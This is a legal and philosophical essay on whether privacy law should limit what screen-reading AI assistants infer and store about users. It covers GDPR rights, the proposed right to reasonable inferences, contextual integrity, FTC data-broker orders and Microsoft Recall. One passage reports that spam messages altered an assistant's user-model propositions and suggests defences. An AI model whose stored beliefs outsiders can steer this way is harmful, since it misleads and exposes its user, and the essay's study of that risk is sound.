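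Ruth can ask to see the proposition, because Article 15 gives her a right of access to her personal data, and after *Nowak* the proposition almost certainly counts. Wachter and Mittelstadt foresaw that companies would plead trade secrets, and that *YS* would let them send a summary instead of a copy. The second obstacle is probably smaller now, because the judges in *YS* were interpreting a 1995 directive that required communication "in an intelligible form", while the GDPR requires "a copy of the personal data". The sentence about Ruth's job can hardly be a trade secret, though the company might claim that its scoring method is one. She has no right, however, to move the proposition to a rival assistant, because the right to data portability covers what she supplied and what the company observed, but not what it inferred.

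Article 16 lets people correct inaccurate data and complete incomplete data, if necessary by adding a statement of their own. This right is simple to apply to a date of birth but harder to apply to many inferences. Wachter and Mittelstadt distinguish inferences that can be checked, such as that a person owns a house, from subjective ones ("high-risk borrower") and predictions (that she will apply for a mortgage within two years). Some scholars would limit correction to verifiable information. Others reply that an unverifiable inference affects the person just as much.

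Ruth's unhappiness is somewhere in between. She is the best witness to it, but people have mixed feelings about their jobs and sometimes misjudge their own moods. Whether the 0.6 is accurate depends on what the score means. If it only records what the system calculated, it is accurate as long as the system did calculate it, and Ruth has nothing to correct. The Advocate General treated the examiner's comments this way. If the score is instead a claim about frequency, about six in ten of all the propositions scored 0.6 should be true. Researchers could test this over thousands of propositions, but no single case can refute it. Even if Ruth loves her job, the score could be accurate, because about four in ten of those propositions should be false.

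It makes more sense to treat the score as a summary of the evidence so far. Ruth's statement that she likes her job is new evidence, and far better than a visit to a recruitment site. A score that leaves it out is out of date, even if it was reasonable when the system produced it. Europe's data-protection authorities took a similar approach in their profiling guidelines, where a patient whose profile predicts heart disease can add information to it. The general user model already revises its scores as evidence arrives, so this kind of correction suits it well.

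None of this helps if the proposition is true. If Ruth is unhappy at work and doesn't want a company to keep a note of it, she has nothing to rectify and must try to have the note deleted.

Whether she can do so depends on the legal ground the company chose in its privacy policy. If it relies on her consent, she can withdraw it, and the company must delete the proposition unless it has another ground. If it relies on its legitimate interests, she can object under Article 21, and the company must stop unless it shows "compelling legitimate grounds", which the GDPR doesn't define. An objection to direct marketing always succeeds. If the company says it needs the proposition to perform its contract with her, Article 21 doesn't apply, and she would have to argue that the company doesn't need it.

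Some commentators would narrow the right to erasure further. On one account, a company may refuse to delete data it needs for the technical development of its app. On another, the money it spent producing an inference can outweigh the person's request. Wachter and Mittelstadt object that nearly every company could make these claims, and that the CJEU allowed in *Nowak* for the eventual erasure of an examiner's comments. Their argument is stronger. Deletion may still achieve little if the assistant keeps the underlying observations and makes the same inference again the next day.

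### The proposed right

As a remedy, Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new "right to reasonable inferences", which would apply only to high-risk inferences. To count as high-risk, an inference must invade privacy or damage reputation, or be likely to. It must also be hard to verify, because it is a prediction or an opinion, and be used for a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, whether or not a human takes part in that decision.

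In their article, Wachter and Mittelstadt propose that an inference should count as high-risk if it is either invasive or hard to verify, though they leave the point open to debate. In a shorter summary for Oxford's law faculty, they describe high-risk inferences as both invasive and hard to verify. The difference matters for assistants because some of the most invasive guesses are easy to verify. For example, "User is pregnant" would count as high-risk under the article's definition but might not under the summary's.

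Before using such inferences at scale, the controller would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference and why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose. It would also have to show whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. At a minimum, it would disclose what it intended to infer, how far it relied on proxies for sensitive attributes, and any counterintuitive link, such as judging someone's credit by how they click. Wachter and Mittelstadt don't want controllers alone to judge whether an inference is too invasive for the benefit it brings.

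They had a precedent in German law. From 2010, a section of the data-protection statute that is no longer in force required credit scorers to use scientifically sound methods and relevant, lawfully obtained data. It barred scores based only on a person's address, and a scorer that used the address at all had to tell the person.

Afterwards, a person could challenge an inference as inaccurate or unreasonable and offer more information. If the inference can be checked, Wachter and Mittelstadt expect the controller to correct it, since accurate data benefit both sides. If it is an opinion or a prediction, the controller would have to consider the challenge but could keep its view. They want to start a dialogue, and they explicitly leave private companies free to decide how to assess people.

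### Hundreds of propositions a day

The proposal suits a credit scorer, which predicts one thing about everybody and can write one justification for it. An assistant, however, might write 300 propositions a day about each user. The general user model has no fixed list of things it may conclude, so nobody can know which propositions it will write and justify them in advance.

Its maker could instead justify the method by showing that the scores are well calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the propositions scored 0.6 turn out to be true. But if 0.6 is also the average score, even a perfectly calibrated system would write about 120 false propositions a day. The maker could also truthfully call the method statistically reliable without addressing whether it is acceptable to infer unhappiness at work from messages to a friend.

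Justifying inferences by subject would work better. The maker could state which subjects the assistant may draw conclusions about, such as current projects and preferred formats, give reasons for each, and commit to storing nothing else. The proposed right would then limit what a user model may contain. This would make the product somewhat less useful, because much of the appeal of an open-ended model is that nobody has to decide beforehand what might be relevant.

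The definition of high-risk inferences is also hard to apply. A suggestion to rent a suit is not an important decision in the legal sense, so most propositions would qualify as high-risk only if they were invasive. "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" is presumably not invasive, though it might be on a laptop that an employer can inspect. A person, or more likely another model, would have to sort the propositions by risk continually.

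Challenging inferences one by one is impractical at this volume. At ten seconds each, Ruth would need 50 minutes a day just to read what the assistant had written about her. If the product lets her edit and delete propositions, as Gumbo does, she already has more power than the proposed right to challenge would give her, since the company could hear her challenge and change nothing. For this kind of software, the duty to justify inferences in advance is the valuable part of the proposal.

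### Case law since 2019

Some of Wachter and Mittelstadt's account is now out of date. In 2019 Wachter wrote that EU case law applied Article 9 to source data only where a company intended to infer something sensitive and the data were a reliable basis for the inference. Wachter cited a 2012 judgment of the General Court, the EU's lower court. The CJEU has since held, in *Meta Platforms*, that neither the controller's intention nor the accuracy of the information affects whether Article 9 applies.

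The court has also strengthened the right to know how a system reached its result. A mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked how it had reached that rating, the agency said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed trade secrecy for the rest. An Austrian federal court found this explanation inadequate in 2019, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the agency had done enough. CK challenged the city's decision before an administrative court, which appointed an expert. The expert wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule.

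In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU recognised a right to an explanation. The company must explain concisely and intelligibly "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, according to the passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* notes that a complex formula or an algorithm would not comply because it isn't intelligible enough. A company that claims that the material is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

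This answers part of the complaint. Under *YS*, people could not obtain the reasoning behind an assessment because it was not personal data. *CK* allowed access through Article 15(1)(h), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, whether or not the logic is itself personal data. Companies also can't refuse simply by claiming a trade secret.

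The ruling may not apply to Ruth's case, though. Article 15(1)(h) refers to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the judgment builds on *SCHUFA*, in which the CJEU treated a credit score as such a decision where a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply if an employer's software used "User is unhappy with their job" to decide whom to promote. Using the proposition to time an assistant's suggestions probably wouldn't have a significant enough effect. A lawyer for Ruth could point out that the Article requires the information "at least in those cases", which leaves some room for requiring it in other cases.

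An explanation also falls short of what Wachter and Mittelstadt want, because it tells a person which assumptions led to a result but doesn't make the company justify them. If a language model writes the explanation, it may not even be accurate. The general user model stores a rationale for every proposition, but nothing guarantees that this generated text describes the process "actually applied".

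### Whether an inference can violate privacy

All of this assumes that people have a claim against inferences. In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz (2022) argues that in many cases they don't. He defends the Inference Principle, which says that someone who has obtained information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy.

In Mainz's example, Smith tells Tom that he is on dialysis. Tom, a doctor, knows that only people with dysfunctional kidneys need dialysis, so he concludes that Smith's kidneys have failed. Smith didn't realise that this followed and didn't want Tom to know it. Mainz thinks that Tom has not violated Smith's privacy. In another example, a neighbour likes to boast about their pickup truck, and a data scientist's model predicts from the truck that the neighbour votes Republican. Mainz thinks that this doesn't violate the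 neighbour's privacy either.

The argument borrows from Robert Nozick, who held that a distribution of property is just if it arose by just steps from a just starting point. If Tom learned each fact properly and reasoned correctly, it is hard to identify a step at which he violated anyone's privacy. Mainz also relies on Judith Jarvis Thomson's claim that people can violate someone's privacy by looking or listening, but not simply by knowing something.

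Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson disagree. They imagine Annabel, an actress who publishes her DNA to promote research, unaware that a specialist could use it to identify a rare disorder she has kept secret. A researcher identifies the disorder and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson hold that he violates her right to privacy, because she waived it only for what she meant to disclose. They accept the awkward consequence that Sherlock Holmes would infringe her right merely by deducing the illness from her stories at a party. Mainz replies that their view would require the data scientist to put his fingers in his ears whenever his neighbour mentioned the truck, if he knew he couldn't help drawing the conclusion.

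That reply is good where the duty falls on people's thoughts, but much weaker for software, because a developer can at least try to build a system that does not draw a certain conclusion or does not store it. Another philosopher, Lauritz Munch, argues that learning a fact by statistical inference is no different for privacy from learning it with an X-ray device. Mainz answers that the difference is whether someone obtained the underlying information legitimately, but admits that this is not a full response.

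Mainz argues that legislators who want law to follow morality should probably not extend data-protection rules to inferences from legitimately obtained information. Whether this argument covers a screen-observing assistant depends largely on what counts as "legitimately". Mainz concedes in a footnote that if Tom had asked about the dialysis because he knew what it would reveal, and knew that Smith did not, he might have obtained the information by deception, in which case the principle would not protect him. A company comes uncomfortably close to this when it knows what its models can infer from a screen and asks permission from a user who does not.

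Daniel is a harder case for Mainz. Mainz argues that everyone draws conclusions about third parties all the time, so Facebook does not violate a person's privacy merely by inferring their politics from those of their friends. But he accepts that Facebook may have obtained the list of friends illegitimately, by importing contacts from users' phones without asking those contacts. The maker of Ruth's assistant could also have obtained Daniel's messages illegitimately, since he wrote them to Ruth and not to the maker.

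The principle also covers only the act of inferring, and Mainz leaves open that someone may use an inference wrongly. Tom's conclusion stays in his head, whereas a user model stores its conclusion in writing, linked to the evidence, and retrieves it whenever it seems relevant. The GDPR regulates storage and use as well as collection, so someone could accept the Inference Principle and still think that Ruth should be able to have the sentence deleted.

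## The view that context, use and harm should set the limit, not sensitive categories

Supporters of the third view would have the law mainly regulate what happens to a conclusion after an assistant draws it. They accept that a note about Ruth's depression can hurt her, but they doubt that a list of sensitive attributes is a good way to identify which notes can do harm. For example, Article 9 covers the note "Ruth is a practising Christian", which may never harm her.

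Some of these critics are lawyers who think inference has made the list of sensitive categories unworkable. Others follow Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which the general user model's audit step applies.

### The case against the list

Solove (2024) argues in *Data Is What Data Does* that special protection for sensitive data is a dead end. He says nobody has a coherent theory of which categories belong on the list. The GDPR, for example, includes trade union membership but not debt. Many of the categories also have unclear boundaries, and companies can often use ordinary data as a proxy for sensitive data.

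The main argument is that rules based on sensitive categories cover either too little or too much. If the law protects only data that state a sensitive fact outright, companies can avoid the rules by inferring the fact from other data. If it also protects data that allow the inference, as the CJEU has ruled, it covers almost all data, and Solove concludes that most organisations are already breaking it on a vast scale. This second problem is less serious than it was in 2024, because the CJEU's recent judgment on doping bans accepts that some suggestive facts reveal too little to count as sensitive. But Solove also argues more generally that nobody can tell how to regulate data just by looking at the data.

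Suppose Ruth's user model contains "Ruth has started seeing a therapist". The assistant could use that sentence to keep her Thursday evenings free, which she would welcome, or a recruiter could use it to reject her. The sentence belongs to the same category in both cases. Solove would therefore make protection proportionate to the harm and risk of collecting, using and transferring data. Collecting or transferring data can create a risk before anyone uses them.

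A regulator who followed this advice would still have to decide which harms matter most. Health and sexuality would rank near the top, because people have lost jobs and families over them, so the ranking might look much like the old list of sensitive categories. But it could also include a separation or a debt, and treat a gym membership as trivial.

Aggarwal (2024) gives a different reason to regulate harmful uses rather than inferences themselves. Restricting inferences protects people's autonomy, but it can also take away later benefits that would have increased it. For example, an assistant that correctly infers that a user is exhausted might hold back her notifications. Aggarwal suggests regulating harmful uses as one way to address this dilemma, perhaps better suited to some industries than to others.

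### The inference economy

Privacy law often relies on people to control their own information. Solow-Niederman (2022), in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, argues that machine learning makes this approach unworkable. People can't tell which data to guard if harmless-looking data can produce revealing predictions. Organisations can also train a model on many people's data and apply the patterns to someone else. A vision-language model learned from other people's text what sertraline is and how separating couples write to each other. Ruth had no say over that training, and withholding her own data would not have changed it.

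The law is usually framed around two parties, a person and a company that collects data. Solow-Niederman adds a third, the organisation that processes the data to draw inferences, and argues that regulators should look at how collectors and processors depend on each other. (In the GDPR, "processor" means only someone who handles data on a controller's behalf.) This approach would help with an assistant whose developer captures the screen but rents a model from another company. A regulator could put duties on the model's supplier, which may serve hundreds of such developers. The approach would help less with Computer History, where OpenAI both builds the app and runs the model.

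None of this settles which inferences to stop. Paul Ohm, a law professor who reviewed a draft, noted in *How to Regulate Harmful Inferences* (2021) that inference can be harm but can also be science, and that the article left some of the hard questions about telling the two apart for later work. Assistants raise the same difficulty on a small scale, since someone managing a long illness may want software that infers which days are bad.

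### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum offers a way to identify a privacy violation without first finding harm. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), she defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, not as secrecy or even data minimisation. A patient who tells a doctor about a symptom gives up no privacy, because the information is going where it should.

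The norms that decide where it should go belong to social contexts such as healthcare, education or family life. Each norm has five parameters:

- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, which is the condition on which the information passes, such as consent, confidence, sale or a court's warrant

Judging a flow requires specifying all five. Nissenbaum argues that street cameras change the transmission principle, because people can normally see who is looking at them on the pavement but not through a camera. This is her reply to defenders of the cameras, who often say that any passer-by could have seen the same thing. The parties' roles matter too, because a norm about what patients tell doctors can't be restated as a norm about what Person A tells Person B.

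Nissenbaum presumes that established norms are justified, but she allows that they can be rejected. She tests them against the interests of the people affected, then against ethical and political values, and finally against the purposes of the context. Medical confidentiality easily passes the last test, because patients who fear a leak may lie to their doctors or stay away, and their illnesses may spread to others. The same test can also justify overriding a patient's confidentiality, as when doctors report an infectious disease to public health officials.

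Nissenbaum disagrees with Mainz about inference, though she wrote three years before him and was discussing companies. She describes a "prevailing logic" under which a company that obtained its data legitimately may derive whatever it likes from them, which is more or less the Inference Principle as a business practice. She argues that permission to hold one fact does not determine who may hold another fact derived from it. The norms about pregnancy, for example, apply to a conclusion that someone is pregnant, however a company reached it. Customers of the American retailer Target might accept that it kept a record of their purchases and still be shocked that it used the record to identify who was pregnant.

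Nissenbaum compares this to a fertiliser bomb, which nobody would defend by saying that its ingredients are legal. American officials proposed registering people who buy large amounts of the fertiliser, so the danger of a product can also justify restricting its ingredients. The example supports the claim she needs, which is only that a conclusion requires its own assessment. The analogy is a little unfair, though, since a bomb has no good use and a conclusion about someone's health often does.

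The theory is hard to apply to raw signals. A mouse click has no meaning until someone interprets it as an order for shoes or a search about syphilis, and no social norm covers electrical pulses. Nissenbaum considers this a serious problem for sensors in phones and household devices. It should be less serious for a user model, which is meant to turn such signals into sentences people understand.

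### Daniel's message in a work email

Suppose that the morning after Daniel's message about the flat, Ruth's manager asks her to take on an extra project, and she tells the assistant to draft a reply. It writes that she would rather wait a few weeks "because of a change at home". If she sends the draft, the information will have passed through three flows.

| Parameter | Daniel's message | Capture by the assistant | The email |
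|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Daniel and Ruth | Daniel and Ruth | Ruth, and Daniel by implication |
| Sender | Daniel, as her partner | Ruth, through software she switched on | Ruth, as an employee |
| Recipient | Ruth, as his partner | The company that runs the assistant | Her manager |
| Type of information | Plans for the week and the flat | The message, then the conclusion that they are separating | A domestic reason for declining work |
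| Transmission principle | In confidence | Ruth's consent, without Daniel's | In answer to a request from her employer |

Article 9 depends mainly on the fourth row. The other rows show what Daniel could object to. At capture, a company he never wrote to receives his message, and it does so on the basis of Ruth's consent rather than the confidence between her and Daniel. This may be acceptable, since Ruth could have shown the message to a friend for advice, and Daniel might even expect that. But a friend would know not to mention it to Ruth's manager.

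If Ruth deletes the phrase before she sends the email, her manager learns nothing. If she reads it and leaves it in, she has chosen to disclose her own situation, and Daniel has only a small complaint. The problem arises when she doesn't notice the phrase or has let the assistant answer routine messages without asking her.

Now suppose the assistant politely declines the project and gives no reason. The email contains nothing about Daniel, and its five parameters look like those of any other work email. Yet the assistant has used a private message to decide something about Ruth's career. This is hard to describe in a theory of flows, because no new recipient learned anything. The computer scientist Anupam Datta urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth parameter for use, and Nissenbaum writes that she is increasingly persuaded, because one company can buy another and acquire data it could not have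 obtained by asking. Assistants seem to provide a better reason, since a single program works in every part of a person's life and can carry information from one part to another without sending it to anyone.

European law already partly reflects these ideas. When a controller wants to use data for a new purpose without consent, Article 6(4) of the GDPR requires it to consider the context in which it collected the data and the possible consequences for the people concerned. The controller must also consider whether the data fall into a special category, so the provision combines both approaches.

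### The Federal Trade Commission's location cases

The United States has tried something close to regulation by harm. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), its consumer-protection agency, enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Since 2022 the FTC has used this ban against data brokers, companies that trade in information about people they usually have no dealings with.

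The FTC sued Kochava first, in August 2022. It alleged that Kochava sold location data from hundreds of millions of mobile devices, and that this data could show who had visited a health facility or a place of worship. In 2024 it brought actions against X-Mode, for selling raw location data, and against several other firms.

The case against Gravy Analytics is the most relevant to user models, because Gravy sold inferences about people as well as location data. The FTC alleged that the company claimed to process more than 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices. It drew virtual boundaries around places and events, listed the people whose phones had been inside, and sold characteristics derived from their movements, including medical decisions, political activities and religious views. Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that the complaint described 1,100 labels that Gravy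 attached to individuals. Hunton's *FTC Finalizes Orders Against Data Brokers over Sensitive Location Data* lists the creation and sale of inferences as a separate allegation from the sale of location data and the failure to check for consent. Mobilewalla, which the FTC pursued at the same time, sold audience segments such as pregnant women and Hispanic churchgoers, according to Khan, Bedoya and Slaughter.

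All of these companies settled. The order against X-Mode became final in April 2024 and restricts its sale and sharing of sensitive location data. The FTC (2025) approved the final Gravy order by five votes to none. Gravy may no longer sell, disclose or use location data tied to sensitive places, except in some work for national security and the police. It also had to delete its historic location data and any products built from that data, unless it made the data anonymous or harmless or had people's consent. The FTC finalised a similar ban on Mobilewalla by four votes to one, and barred it from collecting data from online advertising auctions for any purpose other than taking part in them.

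Kochava did not agree to settle until May 2026. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) would bar it and its subsidiary from selling or disclosing sensitive location data, but the central ban does not mention use. Kochava neither admits nor denies the allegations. The commissioners approved the settlement 2–0, but it has legal force only once a federal judge in Idaho signs it. Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026) still called it a proposed settlement in June, although the legal blog Notice & Comment says the FTC finalised it in May.

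These cases show that a regulator can make companies stop selling what they infer, and delete products built on it, without a statute on sensitive data. They are weaker evidence that lists are unnecessary, because every order relies on a list of sensitive places. Mobilewalla's list includes union offices, political gatherings and LGBTQ+-related locations, while Kochava's includes none of these. If a clinic shares a building with a shop, Kochava may record a visit to the clinic as a visit to the shop. Solove could make the same complaints about these lists as about Article 9.

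The commissioners also disagreed about inferences. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Ferguson supported action over location data sold without proper consent, but not the charges about sorting people by sensitive characteristics. He thought the law does not restrict inferences from lawfully acquired data, a position close to Mainz. His footnote in the Federal Register (2024) cites a Supreme Court case on thermal imaging in which the judges found no principled way to separate intimate details from others. Solove takes a similar view of sensitive data but concludes that regulation should be broader. Ferguson became the FTC's chair in January 2025, so an American company that sells inferences from properly collected data may face less legal risk than the Gravy complaint suggested.

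Ruth chose to install her assistant, whereas hardly anyone has heard of data brokers such as Gravy. Kochava's order allows disclosure if the company deals with the consumer directly, has the consumer's explicit consent, given separately from any privacy policy, and uses the data for a service the consumer directly requested. An assistant could meet those conditions for Ruth's data but not for Daniel's.

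### Harm that has not happened yet

Kochava's case also shows how hard it is to prove harm in advance. In May 2023 the judge dismissed the FTC's first complaint because it did not adequately allege that consumers were likely to suffer substantial injury. The FTC added detail and the case continued, but almost four years passed between the lawsuit and the settlement. Ruth would find it harder still, because if her manager's software inferred that she was depressed and somebody else got the promotion, she would probably never find out why.

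Solove would answer that the law should consider risk as well as harm, and the FTC's test covers injury that is likely but hasn't happened. Someone then has to estimate how risky a sentence in a memory file is before anyone has misused it. The quickest way is to look at its topic, so regulators would probably presume that statements about health or religion are risky. That seems a sensible use for a list of sensitive categories, provided that a company can't escape its duties just because a topic isn't on the list.

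Some privacy losses have no further consequences. *Privacy Loss and Harm in an Era of Inference* (Zeide, 2024) discusses a book by the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone, who criticises the law for recognising that privacy matters in itself while protecting it only as a means to other things. Ruth may not want a company to hold a sentence about her depression, even if nobody reads it. A test based on harm can help her only if it counts storing the sentence as a harm. Contextual integrity deals with this better, because a flow of information can breach a norm even if nothing follows from it.

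### Norms for a new kind of assistant

Contextual integrity depends on norms, but people have had little time to develop any for software that reads a whole screen. One person may think of the assistant as a notebook and another as a secretary, while Daniel may think of it as a stranger reading over Ruth's shoulder. Each comparison implies different rules about his message. Nissenbaum admits that some new practices have no established norm to compare them with. In those cases she would map the flow of information and assess it directly against interests, values and the purposes of the context. This is reasonable advice for a legislature, but it gives a court or a product team much less guidance.

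Companies can also change what people expect. Klosowski (2026), in *Tech Companies Are Trying to Shift the Entire Concept of Privacy (Again)*, points to smart glasses, watches and other devices that record or transcribe what happens around their owners. These devices make people's privacy depend increasingly on the choices of strangers, colleagues and family. If enough people use them, Daniel may stop expecting that only Ruth will read his messages. Under Nissenbaum's theory, unlike one that simply followed expectations, that change wouldn't be enough to make the capture acceptable, because a norm can be widespread and still fail her tests. But somebody has to apply those tests, and the products may be hard to withdraw by then.

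### What a use rule leaves in storage

A rule about use restrains the company that holds a profile, if the company obeys it, but it doesn't restrain someone who steals the profile. In January 2025, the month the order against Gravy became final, its parent company reported that an intruder had taken files from its cloud storage. No limit on how Gravy could use its data would have protected the people in those files.

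Governments can also obtain stored data. The Gravy and Kochava orders both make exceptions for national-security purposes, and police and intelligence agencies were already buying this kind of data. Biometric Update's *FTC cracks down on two data brokers* reports that Gravy's subsidiary Venntel sent the Department of Homeland Security marketing material that described collecting more than 15 billion location points a day. The Supreme Court had required a warrant for location histories held by phone companies four years before that material became public, but buying the data from a broker avoided that requirement. A user model would be more informative than a location history, and a court could order its maker to hand it over even if the maker had promised never to sell it.

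The company may also change its mind or be sold. Nissenbaum notes that nearly all privacy policies let a company transfer its data in a takeover. European purpose limitation would bind the new owner, but Ruth would have to notice the change and a regulator would have to act on it.

Supporters of the third view can reply that storage itself creates risk. Solove's test covers collection and transfer, and the FTC made Gravy delete data and would make Kochava follow a retention schedule. A risk-based test, applied seriously, might let Ruth's assistant infer that she is having a bad week but require it to forget this soon afterwards. The inference stops being useful within days, but a thief or an employer could still exploit a record of it years later.

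## The view that local storage and user control solve most of the problem

Designers who hold the fourth view point out that if a company never receives Ruth's user model, it can't sell the model, lose it to a thief or hand it to a court. They argue that if the assistant runs on her laptop and keeps its propositions there, a guess about her depression is no more a disclosure than a line in her diary.

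Shaikh and colleagues strongly recommend that people host a general user model on their own computer or on infrastructure they control. They worry that others could otherwise use the model to advertise to people, persuade them or watch them. If an outside system gets access, they want that access to be controlled and audited.

The designers also rely on the user's control over what the model contains. Under the GDPR, Ruth's right to erase "User is unhappy with their job" depends on which legal ground the company chose. On her own machine, she can delete the sentence herself, and nobody can invoke a trade secret or a legitimate interest to stop her. This protects her against the risks of stored profiles better than most of what the law offers.

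### Recall after the redesign

Microsoft rebuilt Recall along these lines after the outcry of 2024. *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*, published by Microsoft, describes the current version, which is still a preview. Recall is off for each user of the PC until that user turns it on, and users can remove it from Windows. The PC saves and analyses snapshots without an internet connection. It encrypts the snapshots and decrypts them only after the user signs in with Windows Hello, by face, fingerprint or PIN. Microsoft says it can't view them. Users can pause Recall, exclude apps and websites, delete snapshots and choose how long to keep them. A filter for sensitive information is on by default, but the examples Microsoft gives of what it catches are passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers, none of which would appear on Ruth's pharmacy page.

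Some data can still leave the PC. Microsoft receives any screenshots attached to feedback that users send about Recall. Users in the European Economic Area, but not elsewhere, can export their snapshots to other companies' apps and websites. Microsoft's *Export Recall snapshots* describes a one-time export of past snapshots and a continuous export, which Windows reminds users about every 30 days. Resetting Recall deletes the snapshots on the PC but not copies that other companies have saved.

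The export feature gives users real control, but it also removes much of the protection that local storage provides. Another company's assistant could continuously receive screenshots from Recall and write down statements about the user that Recall itself doesn't.

Encryption on the device has limits too. The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* reports that a researcher got into the rebuilt version with an ordinary Windows login, and that Microsoft replied that the feature was working as designed. Programs on a PC generally run with the permissions of whoever is signed in, so encryption protects Ruth much better against laptop theft than against malware she has installed.

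Products don't always offer local storage and user control together. Microsoft's Project Pantheon saves only what the user selects, but WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) describes it as a cloud program. Someone who mainly fears unwanted inferences might reasonably prefer storing a few chosen items in the cloud to keeping a near-complete record on their own device.

### Where the model runs and what leaves later

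A company can truthfully say that it stores a user model on the user's device even if it first sends everything to a server. Computer History works roughly like this. Shaikh and colleagues also had to run their 70-billion-parameter language model on the research team's servers.

Conclusions can also leave the user's device after the assistant has stored them. Shaikh and colleagues propose, for example, that the user model automatically add relevant context when its user writes to a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot how to turn down a project, and her assistant adds that she is separating and may be depressed. The user model stays on her laptop, but its two most sensitive conclusions have gone to the chatbot's maker, which now holds health data about her and has to meet the GDPR's conditions for it.

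Outsiders can change a user model without seeing it. In the email study, spam messages altered the system's propositions about their recipients. Shaikh and colleagues suggest asking users to confirm anything that seems out of character, or building the equivalent of a spam filter.

User control may weaken as people get used to the software. Several participants who worried about privacy at first later volunteered more data, because the suggestions improved as the system learned more. Two of the five people who tried Gumbo wanted to keep it after the study. Five is a very small sample, and the researchers recruited mostly at their own institution and by word of mouth, so the participants had some reason to trust them.

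Some participants felt judged by what the system had written about them. Shaikh and colleagues ask whether Gumbo should show users the raw propositions, show a sanitised version or hide them entirely. Hiding them might be kinder, but it would remove the safeguard that the designers' argument depends on.

### Whether anyone is the controller

In the strictest version of the design, the assistant runs entirely on Ruth's laptop and its maker receives no data. Both Ruth and the maker have made decisions of the kind that define a controller. She decided to install the software, and the maker decided what it captures, what kinds of conclusions it draws and how long it keeps them by default.

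The maker can be a controller even if it never sees the data. In 2018 the CJEU decided a Finnish case about Jehovah's Witnesses who took notes on the people they visited, including their religious beliefs and family circumstances. It held that the religious community was a joint controller with its preachers because it organised, coordinated and encouraged the preaching, and that the community didn't need access to the notes. In 2024 the court similarly held that IAB Europe, an advertising trade body that had set rules for how its members record people's consent, could be a joint controller without direct access to the members' data.

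The maker would reply that both organisations used other people's processing for their own ends, the community to win converts and the trade body to promote its members' business. Nobody thinks that the maker of a word processor is a controller of every letter people write with it. Recital 78 of the GDPR supports the maker, since it says only that producers of software should be encouraged to take data protection into account. That would make little sense if they already had a controller's duties.

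Recital 18 seems at first to support the opposite view, because it says that the GDPR applies to "controllers or processors which provide the means" for people's household processing. But it leaves open whether providing the means makes a company a controller. Europe's data-protection authorities drew on this recital in their 2021 guidelines on connected cars. They encouraged manufacturers to process data inside the vehicle and accepted that the driver might then be exempt from the GDPR, but they still applied it to manufacturers acting as controllers or processors.

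Whether the maker is a controller probably depends on how much it continues to decide, and for whose benefit. It would be hard to call Shaikh and colleagues controllers just because Ruth had installed their open-source package at home. A company that uses updates to keep changing what its assistant records is closer to the religious community, and closer still if it profits from the conclusions without collecting them. In *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*, a post for the encrypted messaging app Signal, jlund (2025) warned that an AI model on someone's own computer could scan their files and build a detailed profile for targeted advertising. A maker that did this would be pursuing its own purpose on Ruth's laptop, even if no data left it.

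### The household exemption

If the maker isn't a controller, Ruth presumably is. The GDPR's household exemption then frees her from the regulation's duties if she processes the data in the course of a "purely personal or household activity".

In 1998 Bodil Lindqvist, a catechist in a Swedish parish, made web pages on her home computer for people preparing for confirmation. The pages described her and 18 colleagues, and mentioned that one colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. Lindqvist hadn't asked her colleagues' permission, and a Swedish court fined her. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the CJEU held that the exemption covers activities in a person's private or family life, which don't include publishing data on the internet to an indefinite number of people. It also held that the remark about the foot injury was health data. On this judgment alone, the exemption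 appears to cover Ruth, because she publishes nothing.

*Ryneš* (2014) is harder for the designers. After several attacks on his home in the Czech Republic, František Ryneš fixed a camera under the eaves. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. It saved the footage to a hard disk that only he could access, and recorded over the oldest footage when the disk was full. When somebody broke a window with a catapult, he gave the recording to the police, and one of the suspects challenged his right to make it.

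The CJEU held that the exemption didn't apply, because a camera that covers even part of a public space is directed outwards from the owner's private setting. Ryneš had local storage, a single user and automatic deletion, which is much of what the designers recommend, and the GDPR's predecessor still applied to him. (The court added that his interest in protecting his home and family might justify the recording.)

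A screen is probably more like an address book than the footpath. In the same judgment, the court said that keeping an address book or writing letters can be purely personal even if it incidentally concerns other people's private lives. Unlike the people on the footpath, Daniel chose to make contact by writing to Ruth. An assistant that reads his message on her laptop in the evening and shows its conclusions only to her would therefore probably be exempt.

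The requirement that the activity be "purely" personal is harder to meet. Recital 18 describes exempt activities as having no connection to a professional or commercial activity, and Ruth uses the same laptop to answer her manager. An assistant that learns from both her private and work activity can draw on a private message when drafting a work email the next morning, as it did in the draft about "a change at home". If she were self-employed, the same user model would also contain information about her clients.

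An employer that provides the assistant can't rely on the exemption, because it isn't a person acting at home. Microsoft lets a company's IT administrators decide whether staff may save Recall snapshots. If they allow it, each worker must still opt in. Even if the snapshots never leave the worker's PC, the employer would probably be a controller, because it helped decide that they should exist.

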